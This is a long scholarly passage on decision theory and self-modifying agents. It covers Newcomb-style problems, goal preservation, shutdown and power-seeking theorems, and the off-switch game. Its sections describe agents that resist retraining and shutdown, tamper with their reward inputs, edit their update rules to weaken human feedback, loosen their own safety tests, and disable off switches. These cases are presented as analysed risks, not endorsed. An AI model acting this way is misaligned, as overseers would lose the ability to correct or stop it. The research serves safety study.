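Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rule under which agents should stop using it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. They report that some causal decision theorists, including the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and see nothing irrational in it. On this view, the best disposition to have may lead to an act that is not the best one available. It is rational in the desert to make yourself someone who will pay, but once you are in town, it is rational to keep your money if you are still free to choose.

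People who defend taking both boxes usually argue that Newcomb's predictor rewards those she expects to act irrationally, so it is no surprise that they end up richer. They add that someone could just as easily reward people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, and this wouldn't make choosing alphabetically rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how an agent reaches its decision, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

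This reply answers the complaint that the problem is unfair, but it doesn't settle which act is rational. An FDT agent that can see a million dollars in the second box still leaves the thousand behind, even though taking it would now make the agent richer. FDT's defenders say that agents who would take the thousand almost never see a full box. Both sides accept these facts but disagree, as Kavka and Gauthier did over the toxin, about whether the success of a way of deciding justifies each act it produces.

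The disagreement between CDT and FDT matters less for an agent that can modify itself and knows it will face the problem. If it can act before the prediction is made, then under CDT it should become an agent that takes one box, and under FDT it should take one box anyway. The two theories still differ when the prediction has already been made, or when the agent didn't foresee the problem in time.

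### Eve's apple and the excuse of being unable to bind

Even when nobody is predicting its behaviour, an agent can suffer from being unable to bind itself. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) makes the first piece worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4 and so on, and expulsion worth −10. Satan offers her the pieces faster and faster, getting through them all in two minutes.

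Eve believes that taking one piece won't affect which others she takes. Whatever she does about the rest, she is better off with this one, so she takes it. The same is true of every piece, and she ends up with $1-10=-9$. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get

$$1-\tfrac{1}{1024}\approx 0.999.$$

Merely planning to stop wouldn't help, because the eleventh piece would still be worth taking when Satan offered it.

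Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rational at every step and suffers only because she can't bind herself. The binding would have to be extremely reliable, because if she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each later offer, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many pieces. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her position to having circular preferences. Somebody could lead her through a series of trades that she would accept one by one but that together left her worse off, although none of her preferences seems unreasonable.

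Meacham states the defence of Eve as a general principle. If a decision theory has a bad result only for agents that can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He distinguishes binding by having extra acts available, each of which leads straight to the outcome of some plan, from binding by having extra willpower. The principle concerns extra acts. A strong-willed agent that carries out a plan against the advice of standard decision theory is no longer following that theory, so willpower can't help agents that do follow it. Rewriting one's own code is an extra act, while resolute choice is a form of willpower.

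The principle excuses CDT for what happens to Eve, but it can't excuse CDT in every version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, nothing the agent does can affect it, so a CDT agent would take both boxes even if it had always been able to bind itself.

EDT agents do better under the principle. With transparent boxes, an EDT agent can bind itself to take one box before it looks. Meacham also discusses a series of ten baseball games, each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether you will win it. An EDT agent then bets on the Red Sox whatever she announces, because it prefers winning $2 to winning $1 and losing $1 to losing $2. It can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a CDT agent always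 bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself would commit to the Yankees before hearing the predictor.

Meacham rejects the principle, so he doesn't accept the inability to bind as an excuse for either theory. He does excuse a rule for not recommending itself when the agent expects to forget what it knows, to change its utilities or to fail to follow the rule. The bookkeeper's utilities are going to change, so its wish to give up write access doesn't count against its decision rule. None of these excuses applies to Eve or to the agent about to be copied.

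### A policy chosen too early

An updateless agent chooses its policy from an early viewpoint, and that viewpoint may be a bad one. In a case known as counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

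$$\tfrac12\cdot 10{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot 100=4{,}950.$$

An updateless agent therefore pays on tails, even though it knows that it will never get the $10,000.

If the agent, from its early viewpoint, assigns heads a probability $w$, paying is the better policy whenever $w$ is above 1/101. Suppose $w$ is 2%, but the coin lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. The agent would expect the policy of paying to gain $102 on average, when it really loses $89.90. An ordinary CDT agent would keep its $100 on tails and lose nothing because of the bad estimate.

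An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, since its policy can include "don't pay if you find out that the coin rarely lands heads". But this works only if the agent's early viewpoint allowed for such a coin. Otherwise, the agent is in the same position as the one that deleted tool B because it overlooked a situation in which it would need the tool.

An agent can limit the damage by choosing its policy later, when it knows more. The CDT agent that modified itself on Tuesday did this, and lost most of what it could have got from Monday's boxes. Waiting longer makes an agent's policy better informed but leaves fewer predictions that the agent can still influence.

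Another approach is to improve the early viewpoint after the fact. Meacham has proposed a theory, similar to Dai's, in which the agent follows the plan that looks best according to its initial beliefs. A variant uses the initial beliefs the agent should have had if it had been aware of more possibilities, and revises them whenever the agent thinks of a new one. The agent could then add the possibility of biased coins to its initial beliefs and refuse to pay. But if it decides that it should have believed from the start that the coin would land tails, it will never pay, and it is no longer updateless. To avoid this, it would have to add new possibilities without adding new observations, and the two may be hard to separate when an observation made it think of the possibility.

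### Could the agent be inside the prediction?

A CDT agent might take one box without changing its decision rule if it changed its beliefs about where it is. Suppose that the predictor works by running a simulation of the agent, and that the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, its choice causes her to fill the box or leave it empty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that if the agent thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated, taking one box is better by

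$$\tfrac12\cdot 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot 1{,}000=499{,}500.$$

Any probability of being simulated above 1/1001 would be enough, provided that the simulated agent cares how much the real one wins.

The probability that the agent should give to being simulated is less clear when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. Her predictions are then right 75% of the time. On tails, a real agent and a simulated one both face the choice, while on heads only the real one does. Some philosophers hold that the agent should give each side of the coin a probability of 1/2, so that its chance of being simulated is 1/4. Others count the agents and give tails 2/3, which makes that chance 1/3. Either probability is high enough for CDT to recommend taking one box.

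Cooper and colleagues use a generalisation of the second view to ask whether this works for other problems, including those where nobody runs a simulation. They find that if the predictor's or twin's behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy, there are beliefs about the agent's location under which CDT permits the policy that was best in advance. If the function is only continuous, a series of simulation models can still approximate it. But if a small change in the agent's policy can make that behaviour jump, in some cases no reasonable theory of such beliefs always works.

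Even when the method works, CDT may permit worse policies as well. The agent also needs a reason to think it might be a simulation, since it can't adopt a belief just because the belief would be profitable. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, including an accurate prediction. Someone who rejects that suggestion could still accept their mathematics, but would have no reason to take one box unless the predictor might really be running simulations.

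### Commitments that other people can rely on

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot that binds itself because doing so helps people, whereas the hitchhiker and the copied agent bind themselves for their own benefit. The robot aims to increase people's power, measured by how many different goals they could reach and how reliably. In one version of the measure, a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, counts as 1.

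The robot assumes that people expect it to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. If $B$ is the set of acts open to the robot, $A$ is a smaller set contained in it, and $v(a)$ is how well act $a$ would serve a person's goal, then

$$\min_{a\in A}v(a)\;\geq\;\min_{a\in B}v(a).$$

When an agent chooses for itself, adding options can't make the best one worse. Someone who has to rely on another agent's choice may care more about the worst option, and removing options can't make that one worse.

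Suppose a person can press a labelled button to ask a robot for help. They will reach their goal with probability 0.9 if the robot does what the label says, 0.4 if it does something else useful, and 0 if it ignores them. On their own, they would succeed with probability 0.3. Before the robot commits to anything, a cautious person, who assumes the worst, values pressing the button at 0 and tries alone. If the robot commits to not ignoring the button, pressing it is worth 0.4, and if it commits to following the label, pressing it is worth 0.9. The robot doesn't have to know what the person wants, because it can label several buttons and let the person choose.

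To give the robot a reason to commit itself, Heitzig and Potham assume that people are this pessimistic, though they don't claim that people really are. They find that the robot generally will commit itself if it expects people to be rational enough to use the commitment. They also assume that a commitment makes the robot's other acts unavailable. People would have less reason to rely on a robot that could quietly restore those acts, even if it never intended to use them.

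## The chess player that can rewrite its own goal

A CDT agent that rewrites its decision rule before Newcomb's predictor arrives still judges the edit by the money it expects to win. An agent that can rewrite its utility function has a harder choice, because the edit changes the standard by which it judges outcomes. Everitt and colleagues describe an AI system that plays chess through a text interface. It types a move, such as "Knight F3", and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won, and the system's utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects the system to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it find a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. After typing the command, it values a loss as much as a win, and its only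 remaining concern is that somebody might change the function back.

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the best-known argument that an intelligent system would leave such a command alone. An agent that wants to win at chess will win more often if its future self wants to win too. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so almost any such system has a reason to protect its utility function from change. Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless designers counteract it. He allows for a few exceptional systems that would want to change their goals.

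Ring and Orseau reached a less reassuring result in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They studied agents that can alter their own inputs at will, in an environment that can read and rewrite the agents' code. Under reasonable conditions, an agent that seeks reward behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the one that sought knowledge behaved entirely as expected.

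Everitt and colleagues show that whether the chess player would type the command depends on how it values the future.

### Choosing the next version of oneself

Everitt and colleagues model every action as having two parts. One part acts on the world, for example by moving a knight. The other selects the agent's next policy when they model changes of policy, or its next utility function when they model changes of goal. After selecting a utility function, the agent follows whichever policy is best according to that function. An agent can leave itself unchanged by selecting the policy or utility function it already has.

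The agent can make almost any edit at any step, which exaggerates what a real system could do. The one exception is that it can select only policies that have a name, such as the text of a program. This limit is logically necessary. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so if every action could name any policy, there would be more policies than names for them.

The two models overlap almost completely. Any policy is the best one under a utility function that returns 1 when the agent follows that policy and 0 when it doesn't. An agent that can choose its utility function can therefore choose any behaviour. The models differ only if the agent also uses the new function to evaluate its future.

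The utility functions in these models score only moves and positions, so the same moves and positions get the same score whether or not the agent has rewritten itself. Everitt and colleagues could have made the utility function penalize every edit, but that would also have discouraged useful ones, such as a change that lets the agent find the same moves faster.

### Three ways of valuing the future

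Suppose the chess player multiplies utility by a discount factor $\gamma=0.9$ for each further step of delay, counting from the next step. Honest play earns it 0.5 a step. If it types the command, its successor won't care which moves it makes and will earn only 0.1 a step by the original utility function. A steady income of $x$ a step is worth

$$x\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{x}{1-0.9}=10x.$$

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It values honest play at 5 and typing the command at 10, the highest value possible, because the new function would give every step a score of 1, so it types the command.

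An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves whatever edits it makes. It expects 5 whether or not it types the command, so it is indifferent to the edit and may type the command by accident, ending up with 1.

A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it predicts the moves its successor will actually make. It compares scores of 5 and 1 and declines to rewrite its goal.

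| Way of valuing the future | Utility function used | Later moves chosen by | Value of honest play | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future | present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | present | present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | present | successor's policy | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues write the value of an action at step $t$ as follows, where $\pi$ is the present policy, $\pi_{t+1}$ is the one the agent has selected for the next step, and $V$ is the value of everything after that:

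$$\begin{aligned}\text{hedonistic:}\quad & E[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}]\\ \text{ignorant:}\quad & E[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi}]\\ \text{realistic:}\quad & E[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}].\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent would still type the command even if it foresaw that its successor would play carelessly, because the new function also gives careless moves the maximum score.

The ignorant agent resembles a naive chooser, and the realistic agent resembles a sophisticated one. The hedonistic agent matches none of the choosers in the bookkeeper's case. It compares a 10 on one utility scale with a 5 on another, which is meaningless in standard utility theory. But a program can do this if its designer has programmed it to maximise whatever numbers its utility function returns.

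Everitt and colleagues think designers who forget about self-modification are likely to build one of the two faulty kinds. An agent whose model of the world doesn't include the agent itself will usually be ignorant. An agent that maximises its utility function's output at each step, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to change the function.

### Why the realistic agent leaves its goal alone

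Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent acts optimally if it installs the function that always returns 1, whatever has happened so far and whichever chess move accompanies the edit. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

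According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in one edit. An ignorant agent that chooses optimally may therefore rewrite itself at any step, or never.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act as well as the original would have, judged by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far, and some successor policy would choose a worse move than the original after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, adopting that successor is strictly worse than making the same move now and keeping the original policy. An agent that chooses optimally therefore won't adopt it. The next policy must also act optimally, so the same argument applies at the next step.

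For example, a successor might play as well as the original except after an opening that the opponent has a 1% chance of choosing, where its future is worth 1 instead of 5. Its expected value is $0.99\cdot 5+0.01\cdot 1=4.96$, below the original's 5, so the agent rejects it. The agent might still accept a successor that would play badly in positions it will never reach, since this doesn't change how it actually plays.

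Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker version in 2012, that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This is also true of ignorant agents, because they lose nothing by leaving themselves unmodified. But ignorant agents also have optimal policies that ruin them. Theorem 16 shows that none of a realistic agent's optimal policies do this.

The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. The chess player's utility is still its latest reward, so a realistic chess player might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. Ring and Orseau's agents do something similar when they alter their own inputs.

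Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on its edits. A CDT agent has a reason to rewrite itself before Newcomb's predictor examines it, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the predictor violates that assumption.

### A repair looks like sabotage

Suppose the designers discover that they have been rewarding the chess player for capturing pieces when they wanted it to win, and they propose a new utility function. An agent with the new function would sacrifice pieces to win games, and might score only 0.1 a step on the old one. The realistic agent still uses the old function to compare the 5 it expects from keeping that function with the 1 it expects from switching, as it did with the faulty command, and it refuses the change. It would give up as much as 4 to prevent it.

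Everitt and colleagues accept this as a drawback of realistic agents, which lack *corrigibility*, a disposition not to resist correction, alteration or shutdown by those authorised to carry it out. Their lack of corrigibility is an inference from how they value the future, not part of Theorem 16, because the model contains no designers who could change the utility function from outside.

The same reasoning can defeat two other useful arrangements. Designers might build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want. A realistic agent will want to stop this process and keep its current function. Designers might also make an agent occasionally try a random move so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. These moves usually lower its expected utility, so it may modify itself to stop making them.

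Goal preservation is therefore good for people only if the original goal was good. The realistic agent's present goal has the same advantage over later goals as Strotz's eldest brother had over the younger ones, even if the later goals would be better. Some researchers have tried to design agents that accept correction anyway.

### When the agent chooses slightly badly

Theorem 16 requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider one that may fall short of the best expected value by up to $\varepsilon$ when it makes its first choice. They ask how much worse its future might look from step $t$, compared with keeping the original policy. On average over what the agent might observe, the loss is at most

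$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 0.01 at step 1, about 1.75 at step 50, and the maximum of 10 from step 67 onwards, so the agent may then lose everything. Tětek and colleagues also show that an agent can lose nearly as much as the bound allows, so a more careful proof couldn't lower it much.

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is worth only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, and the agent's tolerance of 0.01 applies to that smaller figure. Suppose the chess player is considering a successor that would play perfectly up to step 66 and earn nothing afterwards. Seen from the start, this failure lowers the value of the future by at most

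$$10\cdot 0.9^{66}\approx 0.0096,$$

which is within the tolerance. The agent can therefore bring about a complete collapse with one small mistake, by adopting a successor whose faults lie far enough in the future.

If some observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at the next step, the agent may immediately adopt a successor that fails completely after that observation, because doing so lowers the average by no more than 0.01. By contrast, an agent that can't modify itself, and whose choices always stay within 0.01 of the best, never loses more than 0.01 of the value still available to it.

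A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With $\gamma=0.99$ the maximum value is 100, so a tolerance of 0.1 is the same proportion of the maximum as before. The bound reaches the maximum at step 689.

### Why errors of knowledge don't grow

Tětek and colleagues find that errors in what the agent knows behave differently. Suppose an agent always makes the best choice by its own lights, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. The most it can lose is

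$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=0.2,$$

and this limit is the same at every step. If its utilities are right but its probabilities are off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. An agent that discounts the future too heavily also has a limit that stays fixed.

| Step | Choices within 0.01 of the best | Utilities off by up to 0.01 | Probabilities off by up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
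| 30 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 and later | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still uses that function to judge possible successors, and it rejects any that would act worse by it. The agent keeps its original mistake permanently but has no reason to add to it. An agent that chooses carelessly lacks this protection, because it can also be careless in choosing the successor that will make its later choices.

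These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that real agents will do so badly. Their agent can make any edit at any time, and nobody corrects it. Its utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and it discounts exponentially over an unlimited future. Its edits are separate from its actions in the world, and neither its utilities nor its beliefs depend on them. The size of its errors has a fixed upper limit, whereas a real agent might make many tiny errors and an occasional large one.

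Theorem 16 assumes exponential discounting, so it doesn't apply to Strotz's hyperbolic agent. If that agent foresaw that its preferences would reverse, it would edit its later preferences given the chance, even if it never made a mistake.

Discounted to the start, a collapse at step 67 is a loss of less than 0.01, so someone who discounted the future as the agent does would have no reason to worry. But designers may use a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computing. If they care about step 67 as much as step 1, the agent's small tolerance is a serious problem.

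An agent might protect itself by allowing for its own mistakes, which Tětek and colleagues think could make it more reluctant to make edits. But its reasoning about its errors would be open to the same errors, so analyzing such an agent needs a different model from theirs.

### Edits that undo the ability to learn

The chess player might keep its goal and rewrite the way it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* examines when such edits preserve a standard guarantee in learning theory. The guarantee is that a learner with enough examples will very probably find a predictor nearly as accurate as the best one available to it, whatever process generates the examples. Whether this holds depends on the *capacity* of the family of predictors the learner can choose from. A family has a capacity of at least 10 if there is some set of 10 examples for which, however they are labelled,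 at least one predictor in the family matches all the labels.

The paper proves that self-modification preserves the guarantee exactly when the combined set of predictors the agent could reach through its own edits has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent separately isn't enough, because many small families of predictors can add up to one with unlimited capacity.

In the paper's main example, an agent sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on 10 different points, so the agent could get a perfect score on 10 examples even if their labels were random. That score would not show whether the agent could classify an eleventh point correctly. If the agent keeps raising the degree to fit its latest examples, the degree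 can grow past any limit, even though each increase seemed to be an improvement when the agent made it.

To prove that an agent will destroy the guarantee, the paper has to assume a utility function that directly rewards capacity. An agent without this incentive might still destroy it if nothing limits its edits. The paper acknowledges that modern neural networks often learn much better than worst-case theory predicts, so an agent could lose the guarantee and still learn. The theorem also assumes independent examples from a source that never changes, which an agent acting in the world rarely has.

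The proposed safeguard has two tests. An edit must improve the agent's results on separate examples by a set margin, and the new family of predictors must stay within limits fixed in advance. With high probability, every edit that passes reduces the agent's true error by at least some amount $\tau$. If the agent's error starts at 30% and can't fall below 10%, and $\tau$ is two percentage points, the agent can make at most ten edits. But an agent that can edit the tests may loosen them, just as the bookkeeper could disable the log that exposed its shortcut. The paper doesn't claim to solve this, but it suggests making the tests unchangeable, having someone else enforce them, or testing each change to the tests as well.

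*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a later position paper, applies these ideas to correction by people. It describes a learner that responds to both task reward and human feedback, and that edits its update rule so that feedback counts for less. If each edit halved the weight of the feedback, after five edits the same correction would have 1/32 of its original effect. The agent could still do its tasks well and pass familiar tests. A realistic agent that expected correction to lower its utility would have a reason to make these edits, and it wouldn't have to disobey anyone. Wang and colleagues present this as a risk that follows from theory, and don't claim to have observed it in deployed systems.

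### Proving that a successor is safe

Everitt and colleagues assume that a realistic agent knows what each possible successor would do. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program, the *Gödel machine*, that has to find this out. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that this rule can stop an agent from making even obviously safe changes. Their agent has a default act, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if the component supplies a valid proof that the act is at least as good as the default. An outsider can easily see that this agent never does worse than its default, as long as everything it can prove is true.

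Now suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a successor built in the same way. To use the outsider's argument, it must prove, within its own proof system, that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the agent must use that system to prove that whatever the system proves is true.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this impossible. If a proof system can prove "if S is provable here, then S is true" for some statement S, it can already prove S. A system that could prove this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true, and the agent can't use the outsider's argument to approve its successor.

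Giving the agent this trust as an extra assumption can make it put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent that wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. The agent can press the button now, or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or prove that the button will still get pressed. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. At the next step it reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that doesn't trust its successor's proofs can't complete this argument, so it presses the button at once.

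One partial solution is for an agent to trust a successor with a weaker proof system, which can in turn trust one that is weaker still. An agent that starts seven levels above the basic system can justify only seven rewrites this way. A more promising method allows unlimited rewrites, but the agent trusts its successors only about certain kinds of claim. One example is a claim that a statement is true for every time $t$, where a computation could check the statement for each $t$ separately. "Up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world" is such a statement. Claims about discounted utility can sometimes take this form, because everything after a distant enough date can make only a small difference to the total.

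Fallenstein and Soares admit that real systems don't reason about the world by formal proof, but they think an agent would probably use something like it to gain very high confidence in a successor's code. They also mention an attempt to avoid Löb's theorem by using probabilities, which ran into almost the same problem with the button.

### How language models rate changes to their own preferences

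Evidence about real systems is much more limited. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. They then added outcomes in which the model's own preferences would change. For example, if a model preferred one outcome to another, the added outcome described a future in which that preference was reversed.

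The severity of such a reversal is the difference in utility between the two outcomes. If a model assigns one outcome a utility of 10 and the other 4, reversing its preference has a severity of 6. Mazeika and colleagues measured how severity correlated with the utility the model assigned to the reversal itself. Larger models tended to rate severe reversals lower than smaller models did, which the researchers interpret as a decline in corrigibility.

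This is what we would expect from Omohundro's argument, but it is evidence only about stated preferences. The models answered questions about imagined futures, and none had a chance to prevent a change. Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Even as a measure of stated preference, the result has more than one explanation. A model that cared about people and was indifferent to keeping its own goals could still give a very low rating to a future in which a powerful AI system prefers a famine to a pet parrot, because that future would be dangerous for people. The score also doesn't separate changes that developers have authorised from other changes, a distinction central to corrigibility.

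Another finding from the same study fits less neatly with goal preservation. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. Among models whose answers were consistent enough to analyse, larger models' answers came closer to hyperbolic discounting. If those answers reflected how the models really chose, the models would, like Strotz's agent, have a reason to change their future preferences.

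## The off switch and the loss of every later choice

The bookkeeper that drops its write access can still do most of its job, but an agent that lets somebody switch it off permanently gives up every later option. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to object. The realistic chess player would resist shutdown for the same reason that it refused a better utility function.

Its designers may want it to accept shutdown anyway. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent *corrigible* if it met four conditions, which Thorstad lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The agent must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive them, must tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, and must preserve their ability to correct it as it changes. The last condition is especially demanding for a self-modifying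 agent, because it could accept shutdown at first and later modify itself to resist. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that Soares and colleagues proved that their designs failed one of their criteria, and that they considered the problem wide open.

### Most goals favour staying on

Suppose shutdown leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the agent pick any of three others. If the utilities of all four come independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each outcome is equally likely to be best, so staying on is best in 3 cases out of 4. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

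*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result, which doesn't depend on how goals are drawn. For example, any four different utilities can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest utility in 6 of these assignments, and in the other 18 the agent should stay on. The paper compares goals within families like this one, whose members assign the same rewards to different states. Its agents maximise average reward over an unlimited future, so only where they end up matters. Permanent shutdown is a state that an agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in some other state instead, then in every such family, at least as many goals favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown.

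They illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but dropping its score. In one position, going left gets the player eaten at once, while other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, even though most of them are nothing like the real score.

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. With utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 if only one outcome is open and 3/4 if the agent can pick the best of three. Kreps's formula for the value of a menu works the same way, with possible tastes in place of possible goals. But Kreps's diner wants a long menu because they don't yet know their own taste. An agent in Turner's model already knows its goal, and only an observer is unsure what it is. If that goal favours shutdown, the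 agent gains nothing from having the other outcomes available.

The obvious objection to the theorem is that nobody picks an agent's goal by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good goals and that some goals in a family are more likely than others. If 99 out of 100 training runs produced a goal that favours accepting shutdown, it wouldn't matter that such goals are a minority of the family. The theorem also concerns optimal agents, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward.

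Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the argument to goals that an agent might learn. Suppose an agent has learned a goal that favours shutdown in some new situation. Swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for another new state, one the agent can keep returning to, produces a goal that favours staying on if the agent is patient enough. Both goals fit the training equally well because they differ only in states the agent never visited during training. If the agent can keep returning to several such states, then for each goal that favours shutdown, several altered goals favour staying on.

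Thorstad replies that this argument treats every goal compatible with training as equally likely, as though training taught an agent nothing about unfamiliar situations. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Language models also carry lessons over to new cases, though imperfectly. This is a good objection to treating the goals as equally likely, but it doesn't settle what an agent has learned about shutdown. Training that rewards finished tasks might teach an agent to accept interruptions or to finish no matter what.

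Avoiding shutdown also doesn't necessarily mean harming anyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the theorem would support a prediction of catastrophe only if agents believed they had to disempower humanity completely to avoid being shut down.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot wants whatever a certain human wants, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices: act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

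Suppose the act is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6\cdot 10+0.4\cdot(-20)=-2,$$

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human reliably knows which case it is, she allows the good act and stops the bad one, which is worth $0.6\cdot 10=6$. The robot therefore gains 6 by waiting. This is an option value like that of postponing an irreversible investment, with her decision as the news that arrives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the act might be good and might be bad.

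People make mistakes, however. If the human decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\cdot 10+0.4e\cdot(-20)=6-14e.$$

The robot should wait as long as $e$ is below 3/7, or about 43%. If she is less reliable than that, it does better to switch itself off.

As the robot becomes more confident that the act is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Chance that the act is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a reliable human | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
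|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain the act is worth 10 has nothing to learn from the human. If she lets it go ahead, it gets the 10 it would have got anyway, and if she stops it, it thinks she has made a mistake. So if she never errs, it is indifferent between acting and waiting for her, and if she might err, it bypasses her. Sometimes we want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the switch is needed most when the robot is certain and wrong, and that robot would also bypass the human.

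Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the off-switch problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between a robot that won't defer and one that is too inefficient to help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when humans are fallible, a robot without uncertainty disables its switch.

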